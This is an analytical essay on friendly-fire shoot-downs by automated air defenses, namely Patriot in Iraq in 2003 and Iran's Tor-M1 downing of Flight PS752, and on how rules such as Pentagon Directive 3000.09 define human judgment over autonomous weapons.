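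Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that the developers never fully fixed this and that instructors did not teach crews about it. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". They believed it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. According to an Army briefing after the 2003 invasion, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

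The 1992 paper predates the accidents by more than a decade, and British investigators later reached a similar view of the training. Both facts support these criticisms, which might otherwise deserve less weight because Hawley had argued against automatic mode from the start and had some reason to feel vindicated.

### Missiles that were not there

For the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the units had no assignment to defend against aircraft, although they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. These limits narrowed the function of an already narrow weapon, but crews applied them based on the computer's label for each track, so they did not protect an aircraft that the computer had labeled as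 a missile.

Before the war began, a Patriot battalion in Kuwait nearly shot down a Navy F-18, according to soldiers who spoke to Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter living with the battalion. Riggs (2004) writes in *Blue On Blue* that during an alert, soldiers at the battalion's command post were watching what looked like an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot.

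More often, the screens showed missiles where nothing was flying. Officers and soldiers in the battalion said they had never seen this before Kuwait. They reported it to their superiors, but they could not practice on the false tracks because Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them. A Patriot battery in Jordan had already encountered the same problem, but according to an internal Army report that the Army posted online by accident, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

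### The RAF Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March by British military time), a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it at 17,938 feet. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage, along with statements from British and American witnesses. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew launched.

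So the crew fired the missile. The Ministry's summary does not name the operating mode, but the board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay could hardly have saved the aircraft if the computer had been free to launch on its own, so the battery was very probably in semi-automatic mode for this type of target. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, reports that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire. Hawley attributes both 2003 losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but that reliance can only have contributed to the Tornado's loss indirectly, by getting crews into the habit of trusting the machine.

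The RAF board says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from first detection and the time from the final warning. The board's figure deserves more weight because it comes from a detailed investigation of this one engagement. In a minute, the crew could have called someone with a better view of the airspace, if they had had a good line to that person.

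The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, which had voice and data links. Without its own data link, the crew lacked the wider air picture. The board thought that with that picture, the crew would probably have recognized the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

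The fault in the aircraft's IFF was probably a loss of power. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it had worked. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times during the flight. But the investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission, and they learned that some IFF power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew could not follow the procedure for a failed IFF because they did not know it had failed.

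The battery's Mode 4 IFF equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor and suspected that the poor communications had made them hard to obtain. Still, if the Tornado's IFF had lost power altogether, it presumably could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

Patriot's software counted the missing IFF reply as one of the signs of an anti-radiation missile. The programmers had written its other criteria broadly, to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land in Kuwait could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also criticized the rules of engagement for doing too little to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile, and the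 crew's training for covering generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms.

The board rejected early news reports that blamed the Tornado's crew for leaving the IFF off or straying from the safe route. The aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its rules for self-defense. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, likewise found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. The most important safeguard was the crew's approval, but the crew relied on the computer's label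 when they gave it, and the missile hit the aircraft.

### An F-16 pilot fires on a Patriot battery

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The crew in Kuwait had believed it was facing this kind of attack.

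It is unclear how close the battery came to shooting down the F-16. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery was preparing to fire and that the pilot prevented it by firing first. Government Executive added that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the system had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. If both reports are right, nobody was supervising the battery when the pilot stopped it from firing.

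There are reasons for doubt, though. The Government Executive article appeared four months after the incident, before Central Command had released any findings, and it gives the wrong date for the loss of the Tornado. A radar lock also did not always lead to a launch. The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* quotes a writer named Lambeth, who found that Patriot radars had locked onto "more than a few" allied aircraft. The pilots dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), maneuvered hard and called radar planes to get the batteries to break off, and Patriot did not shoot these aircraft down. The F-16 incident does show that damage to a Patriot battery's one radar can put the whole battery out of action.

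### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before Patriot fired. They also wanted to keep automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so they had fire units put their launchers on standby. An automatic launch requires a track that meets the criteria and a launcher ready to fire, so with every launcher on standby, the computer could stay in automatic mode without launching anything.

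The arrangement made the launchers' status the last safeguard. In automatic mode, an ordinary order to ready a launcher removes the last obstacle to a launch if a qualifying track is already on the screen, whereas in semi-automatic mode a person still has to approve the shot.

Early on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission. The jets were near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division on its way to Baghdad. Intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads.

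A Patriot battery detected what its crew took for an Iraqi ballistic missile and told the battalion's command center, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile coming towards its position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

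In Hawley's reconstruction, the tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the battalion's command center, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the fire units were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track that met the criteria. The first available launcher fired two PAC-3 missiles as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

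The Washington Post reported instead that the command center had ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's wording, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is closer to Hawley's account. It describes an order to bring the battery "to launch status", after which two missiles launched. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching that status, but its public summary did not explain how. Scharre agrees with Hawley that the launch was automatic, and adds that the battery was in semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles. Patriot could use different modes for different classes of target, so how a track was classified also determined whether anyone had to approve the shot.

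The operators could have opened a page of data on the track, which would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the missiles launched before anybody could check. White saw two flashes through his night-vision equipment, reported them by radio and tried to evade. The missiles hit the jet less than 10 seconds later and killed him.

### What the battery was shooting at

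Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley and Scharre instead say that the track did not correspond to any object. Patriot batteries usually spread out to cover an area, but during the advance they were lined up along the highway to Baghdad. Their radars probably interfered with one another, and the computer turned the interference into a ballistic missile track. The PAC-3s flew to the predicted position and switched on their seekers. With no missile there, they locked onto the nearest object they could detect, White's F/A-18.

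Hawley and Scharre's account fits some details better. White's IFF was replying, according to Scharre, and the jet appeared on the radar as an aircraft. Riggs's sources remembered both a missile track and a separate unknown target on the command center's display. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, also suspected interference, but thought the computer might then have matched the false tracks to real aircraft. He also thought the seekers were faulty, because they should have searched only a limited area and not made large course corrections to reach a jet.

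The question may never be settled, since none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs. On either account, the agreement among the batteries and the command center was weaker evidence than it seemed. If radar interference caused the false track, the interfering radars could easily have shared the error. The operators treated repeated reports as independent confirmation, much as the officers of the Vincennes did when several people called the airliner an F-14.

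An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and probably were not certain that they had hit an F/A-18. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### The crews that held fire

The engagement ended when the two missiles hit. The symbol for the supposed incoming missile disappeared, and the crews celebrated what they thought was a successful defense. The battery still had missiles, and dozens of other fire units were ready across the region. The two mistaken shoot-downs of 2003 used three missiles in total, these two and an older PAC-2 that had hit the Tornado.

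About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the F/A-18 of White's companion as an unknown aircraft and then suddenly as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that this battery received an order to launch, but its officers waited to examine the track data. They had more time because they were farther to the rear. The jet returned safely to the carrier.

The next day, the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles on its screens at once. It had lost contact with the command center and had the authority to fire without asking, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, according to the same sources.

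Riggs had left the battery before White's death and relied on unnamed soldiers for these events, so the details are less certain than those in the RAF inquiry. If they are broadly right, people prevented at least one more mistaken shoot-down and possibly several. Patriot's narrow function did not help, because the system had again classified what were probably friendly aircraft as the kind of target it was built to destroy. The Air Force soon withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, and they fired no more missiles during the invasion.

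### The Defense Science Board's three findings

Between August 2003 and June 2004, a Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance. It considered the missile defense a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. The task force also named three shortfalls behind the mistaken attacks, but warned that the data were often too poor to establish exact causes.

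The task force's first finding was that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this for years, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed the problem. The finding fits the Tornado reasonably well, although the fault there was probably in that one aircraft's power supply. It doesn't explain the loss of the F/A-18 if, as Scharre reports, that jet was replying to IFF queries.

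The second was poor situational awareness across the air defense network. Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar planes did not reliably share data or match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". This was plainly true of the battery that shot down the Tornado. The batteries near Karbala were in contact with their command center, but that contact spread the false report and made it more convincing. More links would have helped only if they had brought in information from outside the battalion, such as data from a radar plane tracking White's jet.

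The third shortfall was in how Patriot operated, including its displays and software. The system ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the computer. The task force thought this would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

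This third finding explains the most, because it applies to both losses. The lieutenant in Kuwait approved a label without questioning it, and near Karbala the computer fired before the operators had checked the track. If the operators had been more skeptical and the system had been in semi-automatic mode, either aircraft might have survived despite the other two shortfalls, as White's companion did.

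### One in 20,000, and 18 percent

Patriot looks very safe or very dangerous depending on whether the two losses are compared with sorties or with engagements. Two mistaken shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But U.S. Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable. Both figures are correct, and a table shows where they come from.

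| | Patriot engaged | Patriot did not engage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 2 | 40,998 | 41,000 |
| Iraqi missiles threatening defended areas | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 40,998 | 41,009 |

The one-in-20,000 figure comes from reading across the first row and is the chance that Patriot will shoot down a friendly pilot on a given mission. The person approving a shot is concerned with the chance that the target is friendly, which is the 18 percent found by reading down the first column.

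The answers are far apart because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Let F be the number of friendly sorties, f the chance that Patriot shoots down any one of them, and H the number of hostile missiles, all of which it engages. The share of engagements that are mistaken is then

F × f / (F × f + H).

In 2003, Patriot shot down two allied aircraft over 41,000 allied sorties, or one per 20,500. That error rate was tiny, but Patriot had only nine chances to hit a real missile, so allied aircraft made up two of its 11 targets.

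The 18 percent depends heavily on H, and so on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 200 such missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 1 percent of its engagements. If Iraq had fired none, the share would have been 100 percent. Patriot would have been equally good at recognizing friendly aircraft in all three cases. To get the share down to 1 percent against only nine missiles, it would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, some 22 times lower than its actual rate.

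This is also why the choice of mode matters. Automatic mode was meant for a massed attack, in which nearly every launch would be at a real missile. Real missiles were rare over Iraq, so each apparent one needed closer checking. The software and the crews' training did not account for this difference.

The pilot's figure of one in 20,000 understates the risk to those who flew near a Patriot battery, because many of the 41,000 sorties probably never came within range of one. The Defense Science Board instead counted opportunities for error. It reasoned that with 60 fire units and 41,000 sorties, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could cause a loss. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 2.5 million possible observations, or less than one mistaken shoot-down per million. This makes the error rate look too low, because no aircraft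 flew past all 60 units.

The 18 percent depends on what counts as an engagement. Scharre gives 25 percent by adding the F-16 incident, which makes three cases of fratricide in 12 engagements. That is a fair count of friendly fire involving Patriot, but Patriot did not fire at the F-16, so 2 in 11 better measures its own launches. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Iraq also fired at least six other missiles, which the batteries ignored because they were going to land where they would do no damage. The table omits them because Patriot did not engage them.

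With only two losses, both figures also depend heavily on luck. If Hawley is right about the false track, the battery would still have launched two missiles at it had White been flying somewhere else, but only the Tornado would have been lost. The rates would then have been one in 41,000 sorties and one in 11 engagements, even though Patriot had performed just as badly.

Neither figure includes the false alarms that never led to a launch. Riggs writes that there were hundreds of false missile tracks. If so, a missile symbol on a Patriot screen was much more likely to be false than real, and a launch was far more likely than a symbol to correspond to a real missile. Some false tracks may have vanished quickly or pointed at empty desert. Others didn't lead to a launch because a launcher was on standby or an officer decided to look again.

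## 2003 to the present: Who may fire, and what the rules require

Commanders restricted Patriot twice during the invasion of Iraq, once after each mistaken shoot-down. The first restriction kept launchers on standby. It failed within ten days, when an order to ready them near Karbala led to the launch that killed the pilot of an F/A-18.

According to Hawley, commanders had wanted a second look at each target, but the standby order didn't require one. The order added the step of readying a launcher without requiring a new decision about whether to fire. This step is normally just a precaution, but with the computer in automatic mode, it amounted to permission to fire.

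### Permission from outside

After the second loss, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission from its controlling authority for every shot, even in self-defense. The battery in Kuwait had fired on the Tornado under earlier rules that let units fire in self-defense without that permission.

This was a much stronger safeguard than the standby order because it gave the decision to people outside the battalion, who might have data from a radar plane watching the same airspace. But its value depended on the quality of their information, as Admiral Less's approval of the shot from Vincennes had shown in 1988.

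A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission to fire, so in Hawley's judgment the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". No Patriot unit launched again during the campaign. There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so nobody learned whether permission could have come quickly enough.

How many lives such a rule costs depends mostly on the enemy. Let H be the number of missiles heading for defended areas, k the average number of people each would kill if Patriot did not stop it, s the share for which permission would come too late, and d the deaths from mistaken shoot-downs that the rule prevents. The rule costs more lives than it saves when

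H × k × s > d.

The two mistaken shoot-downs killed three people. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation think tank, told SpaceNews in 2005 that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in Iraq. If "hundreds" means 200, each of the nine missiles would have killed about 22 people. Had the rule applied from the first day, one late permission would have led to more deaths than the rule could have prevented. But Spring's figure is a guess, and if most of the missiles would have hit nobody, the rule would have saved more lives than it lost. After 2 April H was zero, so the rule led to no deaths.

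Two losses are too few to credit the rule with the absence of further mistakes. Both came in the first 14 of the 30 days of major combat, but two losses falling at random over the 30 days would both land in the first 14 about 22 percent of the time (14/30 squared). Some crews had also stopped trusting their screens by then, as shown by the battery that held fire on 15 supposed missiles.

The restriction outlasted the invasion. In 2017 the Air Force still held engagement authority for all Patriot shots, according to Hawley.

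### What the Army changed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading the investigators' files and watching crews train.

The reviews largely agreed on the remedies. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control through new software, displays and training, and also called for safe return corridors for aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training, and complained that they were doing "rote drills" when they should have been learning judgment. Hawley's team recommended more expert crews and a chain of command in which soldiers, not the computer, actually made the firing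 decisions.

A Raytheon spokesman, however, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. That may well be true, but the board's complaint was partly about the design.

Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, thought operators could have more say without slowing the process much. This is plausible for a target like the Tornado, if the RAF was right that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. It is less plausible for a ballistic missile a few seconds from impact. Coyle also suggested telling batteries which friendly aircraft were likely to fly over them, which would take no time during an engagement.

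The Army's main technical response to the problems of 2003 was Post-Deployment Build 6, a new software package with a wide range of fixes. The Army also added a Fire Coordination Center to each battalion's command post. Hawley reports that officers no longer thought two people in a van could safely run an engagement, and that the new center would take over the decision to fire if it proved effective. The center was modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. Vincennes had such a center, and the additional people and screens had not prevented it from shooting down an airliner.

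The Army trained a unit on the new equipment from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006 and then tested it. Instructors completed the scheduled events, but the crews did not reach the required standard. In the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. According to Hawley, these findings were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

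By 2017 the Army had made some of the recommended changes. It had added oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the computer's classification of a track. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. It is less clear how much the displays improved.

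The Army had not made training substantially longer, and its personnel system still moved soldiers out of the control station before they became really proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. This account comes mainly from Hawley, who worked on the reforms and wanted them to go further, so the Army might describe its progress more generously. Still, the pattern is believable, because it is easier to issue software and add a layer of approval than to keep experienced people in a job.

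### South Africa, 2007: a gun that fired without a decision

Rules about who may fire presuppose that the weapon fires only when someone decides to fire it. On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, a twin-barreled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of its safe arc and fired into the soldiers beside it, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. Nobody had mistaken an aircraft for a threat, so this was not a mistaken shoot-down, though lists of accidents with autonomous weapons often include it.

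A fire-control computer can aim the gun, and some early press reports suggested a software fault. The South African military's inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small sheared pin, and the crew seems to have been operating the gun manually. If so, automation probably had no part in the deaths, and the accident is poor evidence about machines that choose targets.

Accounts differ on how the firing ended. In some early reports, the gun fired until its magazines were empty, in which case only the ammunition supply limited the harm. In later accounts, it fired one brief burst that ended before anyone could have reacted. Either way, no one had decided to fire, so engagement authority was irrelevant.

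### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Patriot had long operated under an official requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the requirement, and that officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting it.

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The research group FAS reported at the time that the policy was meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. The Department of Defense revised it in January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous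 Weapons Rules* (2026).

The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so the requirement does not mean that a person has to approve each shot. A commander can presumably exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to place a battery, which mode to use and which kinds of target it may attack. On that reading, the officers who left Patriot in automatic mode near Karbala did exercise judgment, though badly.

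Other parts of the directive are more concrete, and several bear directly on the events of 2003:

- The weapon must keep its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commanders intend. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for more input.
- The controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. A clear warning of this kind might have stopped the tactical director near Karbala from readying the launchers.
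- The military services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do and in exercising judgment over it. Patriot's instructors had not taught crews that the software misclassified tracks.
- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions and again after changes. This would help only if somebody acted on the results, and Patriot's tests had revealed the misclassifications years before the war.

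Under the directive's definition of failure, the aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level by never engaging targets. The Air Force's rule of April 2003 came close to that extreme. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level, so it cannot be used to judge whether Patriot's two mistakes in 11 engagements would have been acceptable.

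The Pentagon's directive also applies whether or not a weapon contains AI. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quotes a defense official as saying that not all autonomous weapons will have AI-enabled capabilities. Patriot's fixed algorithms therefore don't exempt it from the directive, though they might fall outside Aguirre's scheme altogether.

### The exemption for defending ships and bases

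The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive waives this review for defensive weapons that an operator supervises and that target only "materiel" (equipment, as opposed to people). These weapons must also be for local defense of a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship, against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers.

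The exemption seems intended for automatic modes like those of Aegis and Patriot. It does not fit them perfectly, because the provision for bases covers "static defense" and the batteries near Karbala were protecting an army on the move. The exemption removes only the senior review. The rules on testing, training and human judgment still apply, and officials must document why a weapon qualifies.

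The Pentagon's exemption resembles Aguirre's safe harbor for narrow AI, since both apply lighter scrutiny to systems with a limited task. But the Pentagon also requires a human supervisor, while Aguirre's definition of a narrow system does not. A weapon that only shot down missiles would lose the exemption if nobody was supervising it.

The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, which is a weakness when the danger is that the weapon will misidentify its target. Limits on Patriot's intended targets did not protect the two jets in 2003.

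Supervision has a similar gap. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not specify how many lost aircraft would be unacceptable. A Patriot operator who notices an error only after an automatic launch may only be able to prevent the next shot. This kind of supervision can prevent repeated mistakes, but it gives the first aircraft much less protection.

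### Has the directive changed?

The 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision schedule before then.

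The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 version therefore remains the best guide to the rules, though an unpublished revision may exist.

The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI and gives only a few hints about what might change. It calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, and for an updated directive that respects the chain of command, but it does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senator Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking him to explain by 26 June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons.

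In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment involves. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. Such records might have settled what the battery near Karbala was shooting at.

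The draft would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. With such a record in 2003, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have learned of the false tracks already seen in Jordan. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

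## 2020: An Iranian missile operator shoots down Flight PS752

At 6:14 a.m. on 8 January 2020, an operator in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired without permission at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, a Boeing 737 that had left Tehran's main international airport less than three minutes earlier. All 176 people aboard died. The operator had apparently mistaken the plane for an American cruise missile. According to Iran's accident investigators, missile crews needed permission from a higher command before firing.

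Most of the evidence comes from the governments of Iran and Canada, which both have a stake in the matter. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran first explained the launch in its *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) and published a final report in March 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, had a team of officials check Iran's account against classified intelligence and published their findings in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

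Both accounts have weaknesses. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane, and bulldozers were clearing the crash site within hours. The Canadian team had no access to the missile vehicle's recorders or crew. Canada's Transportation Safety Board accepted Iran's invitation to visit the site, but international rules gave the board only a limited part in the investigation (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*).

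### What the Tor-M1 does and what its operator does

The weapon was a Tor-M1, a short-range air defense system on one tracked vehicle. Each vehicle has its own radar and eight missiles, and Iran bought 29 of the vehicles from Russia, according to the Jersey Evening Post. Its designers meant the system mainly to protect valuable sites from cruise missiles and guided bombs. It can hit targets 12 to 16 km away and up to 6 km high.

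One of the system's radars sweeps the sky, and the software marks an object on the screen as a target once it meets set criteria. A second radar then measures the object's position, height and speed. After a launch, the vehicle sends steering commands to the missile until the warhead explodes near the target and sprays it with metal fragments.

The operator has to judge what the object is, ask for permission and fire. The crew has to align the system with north when setting up the vehicle. The rest of the crew is usually a commander and a driver, and some vehicles carry a fourth person.

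A Tor-M1 normally depends on a higher command post for a wider view of the airspace. The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims (2023) describes a standard layout in which four vehicles guard the corners of a base and a battery commander directs them from a central post, which may have a longer-range radar. A vehicle can also work alone and report to a center responsible for a whole sector.

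It is unclear which arrangement applied on 8 January. Iranian prosecutors claimed that the commander of the base was not linked to the national air defense network. But they also charged two officers of the regular army's air defense force, which the families take as a sign of a link. If the vehicle was operating alone, its crew was in much the same position as the Patriot crew in Kuwait that shot down the Tornado in 2003 without a data link.

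### An open airport on the highest alert

On 3 January an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most important generals. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and waited for a counterattack. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, later said the air defense network had warned its units several times of incoming cruise missiles, but no American attack came.

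One Tor-M1 had arrived at Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, around midnight. Iran kept the international airport open, although aircraft using it flew through the area the Tor-M1 was guarding. Iran's military had rated the risk of mistaking an airliner for a threat as "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border but "low" for departures from Tehran.

Its one precaution for those departures was to require military approval from about 4 a.m. before each flight started its engines, so that the air defense network would know which aircraft were civilian. The pilots of Flight PS752 asked to start the engines at 5:51, the control tower passed the request to a military coordination center, and the approval came back by 5:55. The flight was already late because the crew had to unload some baggage, and it took off at 6:12 instead of 5:15.

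According to Iran's final report, the Tor-M1 moved 100 meters at 4:54, and its crew failed to realign it with north. The crew left it on standby until 6:07 and fired seven and a half minutes later.

| Time | Seconds since detection | Event in Iran's final report |
|---|---|---|
| 6:13:56 | 0 | The operator detects a target |
| 6:14:19 | 23 | The operator describes it to the coordination center, but the message does not arrive |
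| 6:14:39 | 43 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 6:14:56 | 60 | The missile explodes near the airliner, and the flight data recorder stops |
| 6:15:09 | 73 | The operator fires the second missile |
| 6:15:22 | 86 | The vehicle loses contact with the second missile and reports a miss |
| 6:18:23 | 267 | The airliner crashes |

The factual report of July 2020 puts both launches two seconds later, which is within its stated margin of error of three seconds.

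Hajizadeh said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the launch came 43 seconds after detection, including 20 seconds without an answer from the coordination center. Perhaps Hajizadeh was counting only the last part of the wait. The operator still had more time than a real cruise missile would have allowed. The airliner was flying at about 500 km/h when its signals stopped, so it covered at most about 6 km in 43 seconds. A cruise missile flying twice as fast would have covered 12 km, which is roughly the air-defense system's full range.

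The operator made a separate decision to fire the second missile. The first had damaged the airliner and disabled its transponder, but the plane kept flying along the same path, and the operator evidently concluded that the shot had missed. Security camera footage published by The New York Times confirms the two launches, about 30 seconds apart. The pilots turned right, apparently to return to the airport. Fire broke out at 6:16, and the plane crashed two minutes later near a residential area. The Canadian team could not tell whether the second missile had done any damage.

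### A display turned by 107 degrees

A radar measures where an object is relative to the vehicle. To show a compass bearing, the computer also needs to know which way the vehicle is facing. If the system's idea of north is wrong by an angle e, every bearing and course on the screen is wrong by the same angle:

displayed angle = true angle + e, less 360° if the sum exceeds 360°.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization put the error e at 107° and published the airliner's true bearing and course at the moment of detection. Adding e to each gives the bearing and course the operator saw. Angles are measured clockwise from north.

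| | True | On the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing of the airliner from the vehicle | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Course of the airliner | 309° (northwest) | 56° (northeast) |
| Course that would lead straight to the vehicle | 323° | 70° |
| Difference between the last two | 14° | 14° |

The text of the Iranian report gives the displayed course as 52°, but Janes, a defense publisher, noticed that the map in the same report shows 56°. Adding the alignment error to the aircraft's actual course supports the map's figure. Iran's final report revised the alignment error down to 105°, which makes no practical difference.

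The last two rows of the table show that the alignment error did not create the impression that the aircraft was approaching the vehicle. An object heading straight for the vehicle has a course equal to its bearing plus 180°. The airliner's true course was within 14° of that, and the error did not change this difference because it rotated the bearing and course equally. From 10 km away, the airliner would have passed about 2.4 km from the vehicle (10 × sin 14°).

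The airliner had left an airport in the southeast and was flying northwest, away from the capital. Because of the error, it appeared on the screen to be coming from the direction of Iraq and heading towards Tehran, as an American cruise missile might. The crew had been expecting such an attack for hours.

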